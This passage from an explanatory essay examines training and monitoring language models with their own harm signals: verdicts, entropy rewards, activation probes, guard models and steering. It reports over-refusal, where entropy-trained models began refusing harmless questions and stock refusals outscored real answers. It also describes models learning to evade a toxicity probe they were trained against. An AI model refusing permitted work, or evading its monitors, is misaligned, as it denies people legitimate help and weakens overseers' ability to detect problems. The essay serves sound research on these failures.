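|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | Ask the model whether a text is harmful, or which of two texts is worse | The wording of the question or principle |
| Confidence | Measure how sure the model was of each token as it wrote | Earlier safety training and the choice of prompts |
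| Probe on activations | Read a score from the model's internal layers | The labels used to fit the probe |

Training a model on a probe's output is only partly self-supervised, because someone has to fit the probe to labeled examples first. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe their signal as the model's "intrinsic" safety judgment, but they obtained it by fitting a classifier to each layer, using pairs of answers already marked as better and worse. Those labels determine which distinction the classifiers learn to detect in the model's activations.

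### Written verdicts

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used an early form of written verdict. They showed a model a sentence, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

*P(threat) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]*

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, its score is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The largest version of GPT-2 agreed with Perspective API on 72.7 percent of sentences GPT-2 had generated, averaged over six attributes, while the smallest did no better than chance. T5, a larger Google model, reached 87.3 percent on the same sentences. But the test used only the sentences with the highest and lowest Perspective scores, and those scores don't take context into account, so a model could have done well by recognizing words.

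Schick and colleagues then used the same knowledge to change what the model wrote, which they called self-debiasing. It leaves the model's parameters alone, so it is a forerunner of the training methods and not one of them. The program computes the probability of each possible next word *w* twice, once normally and once after a line announcing that the text contains, say, rude language. The announcement makes rude words more likely, which reveals which words the model associates with rudeness:

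*Δ(w) = normal probability − probability after the announcement*

If Δ is negative, the program multiplies the word's normal probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.07 after the announcement, so Δ is −0.05. With λ at 50, the multiplier is e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08, and the probability of "idiot" falls to about 0.0016.

At λ = 100, the share of continuations that Perspective flagged fell from 39.4 to 17.6 percent, averaged over the attributes. Human raters found a similar proportional drop in a smaller sample, from 25.2 to 12.7 percent. The method often penalized harmless words. Schick and colleagues point out that it also sets the penalty for each word before the rest of the text exists. In a story about the friends at the car, it would penalize "idiot" before the story could show the woman laughing.

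Constitutional AI is a method that uses a language model's judgments of harm as training data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They asked it to criticize each answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it, up to four times per prompt. They then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, this new model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles. These choices provided the training signal for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. People labeled answers for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

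Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels. This doesn't mean that it understood its mistakes. Its criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models could make their answers less harmful nearly as well without writing criticisms first.

Under one principle, the model had to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." Politeness and friendliness usually go together, but they conflict in banter. The host who called Culpeper a "silly bugger," for example, was being friendly but not polite. The principle doesn't specify which quality takes priority, and a model that tracks wording will favor politeness.

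Newer principles leave more room for context. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. It allows businesses to let Claude curse, but Claude should ignore instructions to demean users "in ways they would not want." The harm then depends on what the listener wants instead of on a list of words, which is close to how linguists understand offense. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

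*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) converts that constitution into separate criteria, each with its own score and adjustable weight. Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate criteria, not opposite ends of one scale. The same design could score crude wording and contempt separately, so developers could lower the weight on crude wording without tolerating more contempt.

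Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train a model to apply principles it has never seen. The model drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles in its instructions, and revises it if necessary. During training, the principles change from prompt to prompt, so the model cannot succeed by memorizing one set. In one version, the original model, Tulu 3 8B, also judged the answers during reinforcement learning. An outside judge compared the results with those of the original model when it simply had the principles in its instructions:

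| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Imitating critiques and revisions only | 78.2% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, judged by the original model | 89.2% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, judged by a stronger model | 94.7% |

A model can therefore learn something from its own verdicts that it did not learn by imitation, although this one was first trained to imitate critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. With this method, a deployer could write a principle such as "Friendly insults are welcome in this group chat," but nobody has tested whether the model would then judge friendly insults correctly.

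### Confidence as a reward

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, do not ask the model for a verdict at all. They noticed that models with safety training are surer of their words when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply with it. They measure this with entropy, which is low when a model strongly favors one next token and high when many seem possible:

*entropy at one token = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …]*

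Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and another has 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13. If four tokens are equally likely, it is about 1.39. On 1,000 attempted jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping with something it would normally refuse), entropy in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.48 for safe answers and 1.16 for harmful ones.

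Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning, uses the negative of this average as the reward:

*reward = −(average entropy over the tokens of the answer)*

The model writes four answers to each prompt. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training used about 15,000 prompts, supplied without labels or answers. The researchers mention 20,000 in their appendix, but 30 training steps of 512 prompts come to 15,360, which probably explains the difference.

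| Model | Jailbreaks resisted, before → after | ToxiGen score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% → 99.1% | 53.1 → 53.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6% → 100.0% | 42.7 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% → 98.7% | 52.6 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% → 99.9% | 57.3 → 57.6 |

*Safety Instincts*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is good evidence that rewarding a model's confidence can strengthen its refusals. This training sharply increased resistance to jailbreaks. With random rewards instead, Llama-3.1-8B's resistance rose by less than a percentage point, and with rewards for high entropy, it fell to 72.1 percent. Scores in mathematics and programming mostly held up or improved slightly.

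The training results are poor evidence that a model's confidence measures harm. Scores on ToxiGen, used here to test how well a model detects implicit toxicity, rose by less than one point in every model. The researchers' explanation for the entropy gap suggests why. Safety training teaches a model to refuse in a few set phrases, so once it has written "I'm sorry, but I," the next few words are nearly certain. Low entropy then shows that the model is using a familiar phrase, which can be unkind as well as safe. For example, "heart" is almost as predictable after "Bless your," and "Bless your heart" can be an insult.

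The choice of prompts also partly replaces labels. The prompts came from a safety dataset in which many requests are harmful, so a confident refusal was usually right. If someone instead asked for a rude birthday toast for an old friend, and the model wrote three original toasts and one stock refusal, the refusal would probably have the lowest entropy and so earn the highest reward. With longer training, the models began to refuse some harmless questions, which is partly why Shen and colleagues stopped after 30 steps.

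### A probe as the judge

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B against the toxicity probes described earlier, which they had fitted to Detoxify's labels. In their main experiment, from October 2025, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and a probe scored the activations behind each reply. They used the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred answer and the highest-scoring one as the rejected answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they trained another model on pairs selected using Detoxify directly.

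Training on a signal can ruin it. A model might learn to keep its probe score low while writing text that is just as toxic, and the probe would then be useless as a monitor. Wehner and Fritz therefore checked how well several probes could still separate toxic replies from other replies after training. The scores below are AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies (23% before) | Probes used in training | Probes kept aside | New probes fitted afterward |
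|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxicity rates come from only 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11 and 14 percent is three replies and could easily be chance. More surprisingly, the probes still worked, and worked better than after training with Detoxify. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the features the probe reads are useful for learning to prefer one reply over another, so training preserves them. A simpler explanation is that the probe only selected the replies, so training adjusted the probabilities of those texts without directly pushing the model to lower its probe score.

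In their other experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments while directly penalizing the probe's estimated probability of toxicity. Toxic replies rose from 22 to 35 percent with the penalty and to 38 percent without it. The single probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, a sign of mild evasion. A newly fitted probe reached 0.973, so the information was still in the activations. They ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy.

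Deng and colleagues also used probes to train larger models. Their method reduced Llama-2-7B's average rate of unsafe answers to 21.4 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for ordinary preference training. Repeatedly scoring new answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter model reduced the rate further, to 17.1 percent, but took about 300 times as much computation. These results are a good reason to use probes, and the probes' errors will matter more if the approach spreads.

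Probes that still work after training may still be wrong about offense, because the labels for this check also came from Detoxify. If Detoxify and a probe both classify a friendly obscenity as toxic, their agreement raises the probe's AUROC.

### How training could favor polite hostility

The toy model from the discussion of how researchers find a toxicity direction shows what could happen if the signal follows words. This is a derivation from invented numbers, not an experimental result. The direction learned from hostile insults and neutral remarks gives each reply the score:

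*score = (3 × rude wording + hostility) / √10*

Reducing rude wording by one unit lowers the score by 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, while reducing hostility by one unit lowers it by 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Suppose training rewards lower scores, and a model has written a hostile insult with rude wording at 3 and hostility at 1. Removing only the hostility lowers the score from 3.16 to 2.85. Removing only the rude wording lowers it from 3.16 to 0.32, which is 90 percent of the possible improvement. Training therefore strongly favors a cruel message in polite words over a friendly insult.

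The reply with neither problem still has the lowest score, so training does not have to end in polite hostility. Whether it does depends on how hard each change is. Suppose training penalizes a model for moving away from its original behavior, with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of change. Removing a unit of rude wording then lowers the score by more than the penalty, but removing a unit of hostility does not, so the model learns to be hostile in polite language. If the penalty instead rises with the square of the change, the best path removes three units of rude wording for every unit of hostility, and in this example both would reach zero together.

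How researchers fit the probe also affects its scores. Wehner and Fritz standardized their activations first, which in the toy model makes a friendly insult and a polite cruelty score the same. Their labels could still make the probe give more weight to wording, since Detoxify would presumably label many friendly obscenities toxic.

No published study appears to have measured whether a model trained on its own judgments of harm still produces polite hostility, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Waldis and colleagues' layer-skipping experiment suggests that the information restraining OLMo was mainly about explicit words. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models could respond too harshly to harmful prompts, presumably in clean language, or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Rewriting the training principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed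 to help.

The results for self-debiasing suggest that this problem may not affect every signal. Human raters found that it reduced threats by 47 percent and profanity by 46 percent, even though threats depend less on single words. If the model had associated toxicity only with swear words, profanity should have fallen much more than threats. But this evidence is limited, because fewer than one in ten of the original continuations contained a threat, and an open threat such as "I'm going to kill you" is very different from condescension.

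A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a model's replies from before and after training, ask people to rate how much contempt each one expresses, and count the rude words separately. If rude words fell by 80 percent and contempt by only 20 percent, training would mostly have changed the wording.

### Errors that the judge shares

Researchers could miss this failure if they used the same signal to check the result. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, made up of 10 hostile insults, 10 friendly insults, 10 polite cruelties and 70 harmless remarks. A signal that follows rude words flags the 20 insults. Training then turns the hostile insults into polite cruelties and the friendly insults into bland remarks:

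| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the signal | 20 | 0 |
| Offensive to the listener | 20 | 20 |
| Friendly insults | 10 | 0 |

After training, just as many replies hurt someone as before, and the friendly replies have disappeared, but the signal detects no offense. Collecting more replies would not reveal the problem, because the signal would make the same mistake on each of them.

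Averaging several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that using 16 principles made their preference model more robust, probably because the quirks of each principle partly canceled out. But one language model interpreted all 16, so averaging would not cancel any mistake it made with every principle. The ten probes that Wehner and Fritz trained pointed in quite different directions but learned from the same classifier, so averaging them would not remove that classifier's bias against friendly swearing. A judge from another company may share this bias if both companies filtered their training text with similar tools.

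Human annotators can reveal errors that models share. Bell and colleagues hired 162 annotators to check the language model that judged their results. Across the principles and subjects they checked, the annotators' majority vote favored the newly trained model in 85.3 percent of comparisons, while the judge model chose it in 91.3 percent. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but it would have gone unnoticed without the annotators. To judge offense, annotators would need to see the situation and understand the group involved, or they might repeat the model's mistake.

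### Correcting the signal

A model writing out its judgment can consider a whole exchange, including the listener's reaction, which a probe on a single layer may miss. In Bai and colleagues' tests, larger models judged answers more accurately when they reasoned step by step. The best current models are good at recognizing mock politeness when asked, so their self-critiques could well catch polite cruelty that a toxicity direction would miss.

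A model may not apply the principles in its instructions. *Reflect* (2026) reports that when a model used an existing method to criticize its own answers, its feedback sometimes followed principles it had probably learned in earlier training instead of the ones provided. A model whose earlier training discouraged all swearing might therefore reject banter even when the instructions allow it. Chance and Chang's results for reclaimed slurs also suggest this.

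A small set of banter labeled by people might correct a probe, depending on how researchers use it. Suppose they add 10 friendly insults, labeled harmless, for every 100 neutral remarks in the toy example. The harmless average moves from (0, 0) to (0.27, 0), which changes the difference between the averages from (3, 1) to (2.73, 1). Rude wording still counts nearly three times as much as hostility. For the two to count equally, researchers would have to add 200 friendly insults for every 100 neutral remarks.

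A trained probe can learn more from the same 10 examples. It has to put hostile insults at (3, 1) on one side of its threshold and friendly insults at (3, 0) on the other, and they differ only in hostility. With a weak enough penalty on large weights, training would in principle lead the probe to rely on hostility alone. It would then also recognize polite cruelty without labeled examples of it. Real activations have thousands of entries, so a probe could instead memorize a few friendly insults. The examples would therefore need to cover many speakers and settings. Schwarz's success with matched examples of harmful requests is encouraging.

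A model's judgments of reclaimed slurs would be harder to correct this way, because members of the same community often disagree about these words. The labels would need to record the share of people who objected. Otherwise, the model would learn whichever opinion was chosen as the label.

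## Monitoring and steering with the internal concept

Developers can also use a model's internal signals without training the model on them, either to flag harmful text or to steer what the model writes. These uses normally don't change the model's parameters, so a developer who finds a mistake can switch the method off.

### Reading harm from every layer

Developers often screen messages with a guard model, a separate language model that labels text safe or unsafe. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, an alternative that uses less compute and reads the activations of an ordinary model.

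At each layer, SIREN averages a text's activations over its tokens and trains a linear probe on the averages to predict whether the text is harmful. A penalty pushes most of the probe's weights toward zero. SIREN then calculates each weight's share of the layer's total and keeps the activation entries with the largest shares until their sum passes a threshold. For example, if a layer had five entries with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, SIREN would keep the first two at a threshold of 0.6. In Llama-3.2-1B, that threshold kept 571 of 32,706 entries across all layers.

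The next step gives each layer a weight based on how well its probe did on validation data:

*layer weight = (layer's F1 − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)*

If three layers score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the worst layer has no effect. SIREN multiplies the kept activations by these weights, joins them into one list and passes it to a small neural network, which makes the final decision. Unlike a linear probe, this network could learn that rude wording matters less when the text also shows closeness, but only if its training examples include such cases.

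Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had built from the same underlying models. These are average F1 scores, out of 100, over seven benchmarks:

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, compared with about 4 billion for the guard model. It also uses roughly a quarter of the guard model's computation to classify a text, because it does not write out an answer.

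Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, which gave it an advantage in the comparison because it could learn what each benchmark counts as harmful. But SIREN also beat the guard models on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it had not trained on, so this advantage does not explain its whole lead.

SIREN can also score a reply while the model is still writing it, by averaging over the tokens so far. This is useful for stopping dangerous instructions early. With banter, an early decision could come before there is enough text to tell that the insult was friendly.

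### What the benchmarks leave out

At least one of the seven benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation benchmark, allows for quotation. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote its labeling rules in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The rules accept hate speech quoted for commentary but have no category for banter or reclaimed slurs. They label "I will kill you" as violent, although Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

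The other six benchmarks consist mainly of prompts to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, which probably contain little teasing between friends. A few reclaimed slurs may appear, but Jiao and colleagues report only one overall score for each benchmark, which doesn't show how SIREN handles them. The results are good evidence that SIREN can detect dangerous requests, but weak evidence about offense between people.

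Some guard models have faced a more relevant test. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tried several systems on HateCheck, a collection of short hateful and harmless statements. Its harmless statements include reclaimed slurs, ordinary profanity and counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate in order to reject it. Here are the English results:

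| System | Harmless statements flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The smaller Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models that Jiao and colleagues used for comparison, wrongly flagged 52 percent of the reclaimed slurs and about 65 percent of the counter-speech. The larger version made fewer errors of both kinds, so size seems to help. PolyGuard caught almost all the implicit hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless statements.

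Developers built these guard models to check requests to chatbots, so HateCheck tests them outside their intended use. Jiao and colleagues did not run SIREN on HateCheck. Doing so would take little work and would show whether reading the internal layers improves the handling of reclaimed slurs or only the detection of dangerous requests.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a platform carries 10,000 messages. Of these, 200 are hostile, 800 are friendly but contain rude words, and 9,000 are neither. A monitor that relies on wording catches 170 of the hostile messages. It also flags 720 of the friendly ones and none of the rest. The share of its flags that are right, called precision, is:

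*precision = 170 / (170 + 720) ≈ 0.19*

In this invented example, the monitor catches 85 percent of the hostile messages and classifies 92.5 percent of all messages correctly, but about four out of five of its flags are wrong. Real monitors can have the same problem wherever friendly rudeness is much more common than hostility.

If the platform had only 20 friendly messages with rude words, the same monitor would flag 18 of them, and its precision would be 170/188, or about 90 percent. It could therefore work well in comments under news articles and badly in a group chat.

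Severe hostility can be much rarer than in this example. Markov and colleagues found hateful content involving threats in 17 of every 100,000 prompts sampled from OpenAI's users. A monitor that caught all 17 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other prompts would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

Precision also doesn't account for the 30 hostile messages that the monitor missed. These are probably the polite ones, since the monitor relies on wording. A person whose abuser always writes politely might get no protection from it, even though it catches 85 percent of hostile messages overall.

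### Steering away from toxicity

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used sparse features to steer GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text. For each model, they picked the features that responded most to a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, then discarded those whose descriptions on Neuronpedia were irrelevant. This method would have been unlikely to select a feature for contempt expressed in polite language.

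They steered by subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction from the activation. One version did this at every token. Another did it throughout a text if any of its tokens activated a toxic feature, and a third did it only at the tokens that activated one. The last two versions would have no effect on a polite insult that activated none of the chosen features.

At high strengths, steering reduced toxicity by up to 20 percent more than competing methods. Gemma's average toxicity score fell to 0.11 out of 1, and its writing stayed about as fluent as before. GPT-2 Small's score fell almost to zero, but under constant steering at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly all its output was incoherent. Incoherent text is rarely insulting, so a low score at those strengths means little. The scores came from Detoxify, which counts friendly profanity as toxic, so we can't tell from them whether steering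 removed hostility or just rude words.

Goyal and colleagues also asked a chat version of Gemma about the history of swear words and why slurs are harmful. The steered model still gave correct answers, but it censored or garbled some of the words. The researchers call this the ideal outcome, which it may be for many chatbots. The censoring also suggests that steering affects a word even when the model only mentions it in an explanation, as the lexical hypothesis predicts. The researchers acknowledge that their way of choosing features may miss toxicity that depends on context, and they recommend human review to avoid removing harmless profanity.

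Steering along one direction can also neglect rare kinds of toxicity. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, trained five probes on Jigsaw's comments, for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic language. The data contained 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats, so a single probe would learn much more about obscenity. As GPT-2 Large writes each token, DAPI measures how closely the average activation *x* lines up with each probe's direction *w*:

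*cosine similarity = (w · x) / (length of w × length of x)*

It subtracts the direction with the highest similarity, or nothing if every similarity is negative. These are Perspective's scores for the model's output, grouped by the kind of toxicity in the prompt:

| Kind of prompt | No steering | One direction | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Insult | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
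| Identity hate | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Threat | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The extra directions made little difference for obscenity but halved the scores for threats and identity hate. When Cho and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength at every step, the overall score fell to 0.089, compared with 0.415 without steering, with almost no loss of fluency.

This is a good reason to represent harm in more detail. But the tokens closest to the identity-hate direction are "homosexuals," "gays," "lesbians" and "LGBT," mostly neutral names for people whom hate speech often targets. Subtracting this direction might make the model avoid mentioning these groups at all, and a toxicity score would not reveal that.

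None of these experiments measured how steering affects rudeness that the user wants. If a novelist asks for dialogue between two old friends, a model steered away from offensiveness might make them too polite to each other.

### Why removing a few components does little

Lee and colleagues found components in GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic words. When Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) suppressed these "toxic vectors" in *GloSS over Toxicity*, the model's toxicity score fell by less than 0.08 from an initial 0.48.

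Their explanation is that each layer's perceptron adds up thousands of vectors, many of which push slightly toward toxicity. Suppose ten strong vectors each push by 1 and 1,000 weak ones each push by 0.05. The total push is 10 + 50 = 60, so removing all ten strong vectors still leaves 50. The weak vectors compensate for the removal only in the sense that they already supplied most of the push.

To test this, Duan and colleagues changed the signs of the activations so that the vectors all pushed toward toxicity or all pushed away from it. The toxicity score stayed close to 1 in the first case and dropped toward 0 in the second. The intervention is extreme, so it shows that the combined push can control toxicity, but not how much it does so in normal use.

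GloSS, their own method, finds toxic directions that several layers share and removes them from the perceptrons' parameters. It therefore edits the model, unlike steering, but needs no retraining. It reduced the toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.21 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.43 to 0.27 in Mistral 7B. To choose the directions, GloSS compares each one with the model's vocabulary:

*toxicity score of a direction = share of its closest tokens that appear on a list of bad words*

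A direction scores 0.75 if 15 of its 20 closest tokens are on the list. A direction for condescension would probably score close to zero, because someone can speak to a woman as if she were a child without using any word on a list of bad words. GloSS could therefore remove rude wording thoroughly and still leave the model able to express contempt politely.

### Who bears the errors

People who speak a stigmatized dialect are among those most at risk of false flags. Sabadin and colleagues trace the evidence to 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

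The problem appears to persist. Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, in *How AI Fails*. Its average scores for text in African American English were 1.8 times as high for toxicity, and 8.8 times as high for identity hate, as its scores for text in standard American English.

Averages like these are hard to interpret unless the texts in the two dialects have the same content. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) therefore had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image descriptions in five dialects, then used them to test filters that screen prompts for image generators. One filter gave a harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it a toxicity score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. It wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English.

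Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts until the prompts' representations shifted as much as those of the dialect versions. The typos did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect, not just unfamiliar spelling. The main weakness is that a model wrote the dialect versions and may have exaggerated features of real speech.

The errors went in both directions. The filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0 percent of the toxic prompts in standard English and 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English. Dialect speakers can therefore have harmless messages blocked and also get less protection from toxic ones. Training a filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the gap.

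Jiao and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads a model's activations could have the same bias, but they do not measure it for SIREN. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias beyond simple toxicity filters, in the reward models that score answers during a chatbot's training. These models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on African American language and often gave higher scores to the mainstream version of a text.

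People who use reclaimed slurs within their own group face a similar risk. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in Chance and Chang's audit. Even a monitor that treats a rude word the same way whoever writes it can wrongly flag one group far more often than another. In the earlier example, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 messages come from a community where friendly insults are common, and that this community wrote 600 of the 800 friendly messages with rude words. The monitor would wrongly flag 540 of the community's messages, or 27 percent, and 180 of the other 8,000, or about 2 percent.

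The opposite error, missing polite abuse, harms the people targeted. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024. On ToxiGen's mostly implicit statements, Perspective missed 75 percent of the toxic ones and flagged only 1 percent of the benign ones. Amazon's service missed 52 percent and flagged 7 percent, while Google's missed 36 percent and flagged 39 percent. The words that contributed most to the misses included "lucky," "health" and "brave." This suggests that such services may struggle to detect mock politeness, which often consists almost entirely of pleasant words.

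The same people can suffer both errors. Google's service labeled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people toxic, although only half of the statements were toxic. A Jewish user could have an ordinary post about their own community blocked and still receive polite abuse that the service misses.

### When a crude signal is good enough

A signal that follows wording is still useful where friendly rudeness is rare. If a company already runs the model it wants to monitor, getting the activations that SIREN reads takes little extra computation.

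Some exceptions are also too rare to affect an overall estimate. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined whether counter-speech looked toxic only because it repeated other people's slurs. Removing quotations and replacing the slurs with "person" barely changed the toxicity estimates. Crude scores may therefore be adequate for studying average toxicity in a large collection of replies, but relying on them for moderation could still get a person's reply deleted for quoting a slur.

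A crude signal can also serve as a first filter. In the base-rate example, a second reader would check only the 890 flagged messages, about 9 percent of the 10,000. This reader could be a person or a capable language model, and would see the whole conversation. If the reader judged 90 percent of both kinds of message correctly, they would confirm 153 of the 170 flagged hostile messages and mistake 72 of the 720 friendly ones for hostile. Precision would rise from 19 to 68 percent, but the platform would catch 153 of the 200 total hostile messages instead of 170.

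Hartmann and colleagues describe systems that send a person only the messages whose scores are close to the threshold. A friendly obscenity may score far above the threshold, and such a system would then remove it without review. Reviewing every flagged message before deleting it or suspending its author would be safer. A monitor with 19 percent precision could reasonably trigger a prompt such as "Are you sure you want to post this?" but should not ban anyone by itself.

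Reviewing flagged messages does not help with polite insults, because the filter never flags them. Markov and colleagues also sent randomly chosen messages for labeling, and a platform could do the same to look for missed abuse. But only 30 of the 9,110 unflagged messages in the example are hostile, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one. User reports would probably find polite abuse faster, since the person who receives a barbed "Bless your heart" often knows the context.
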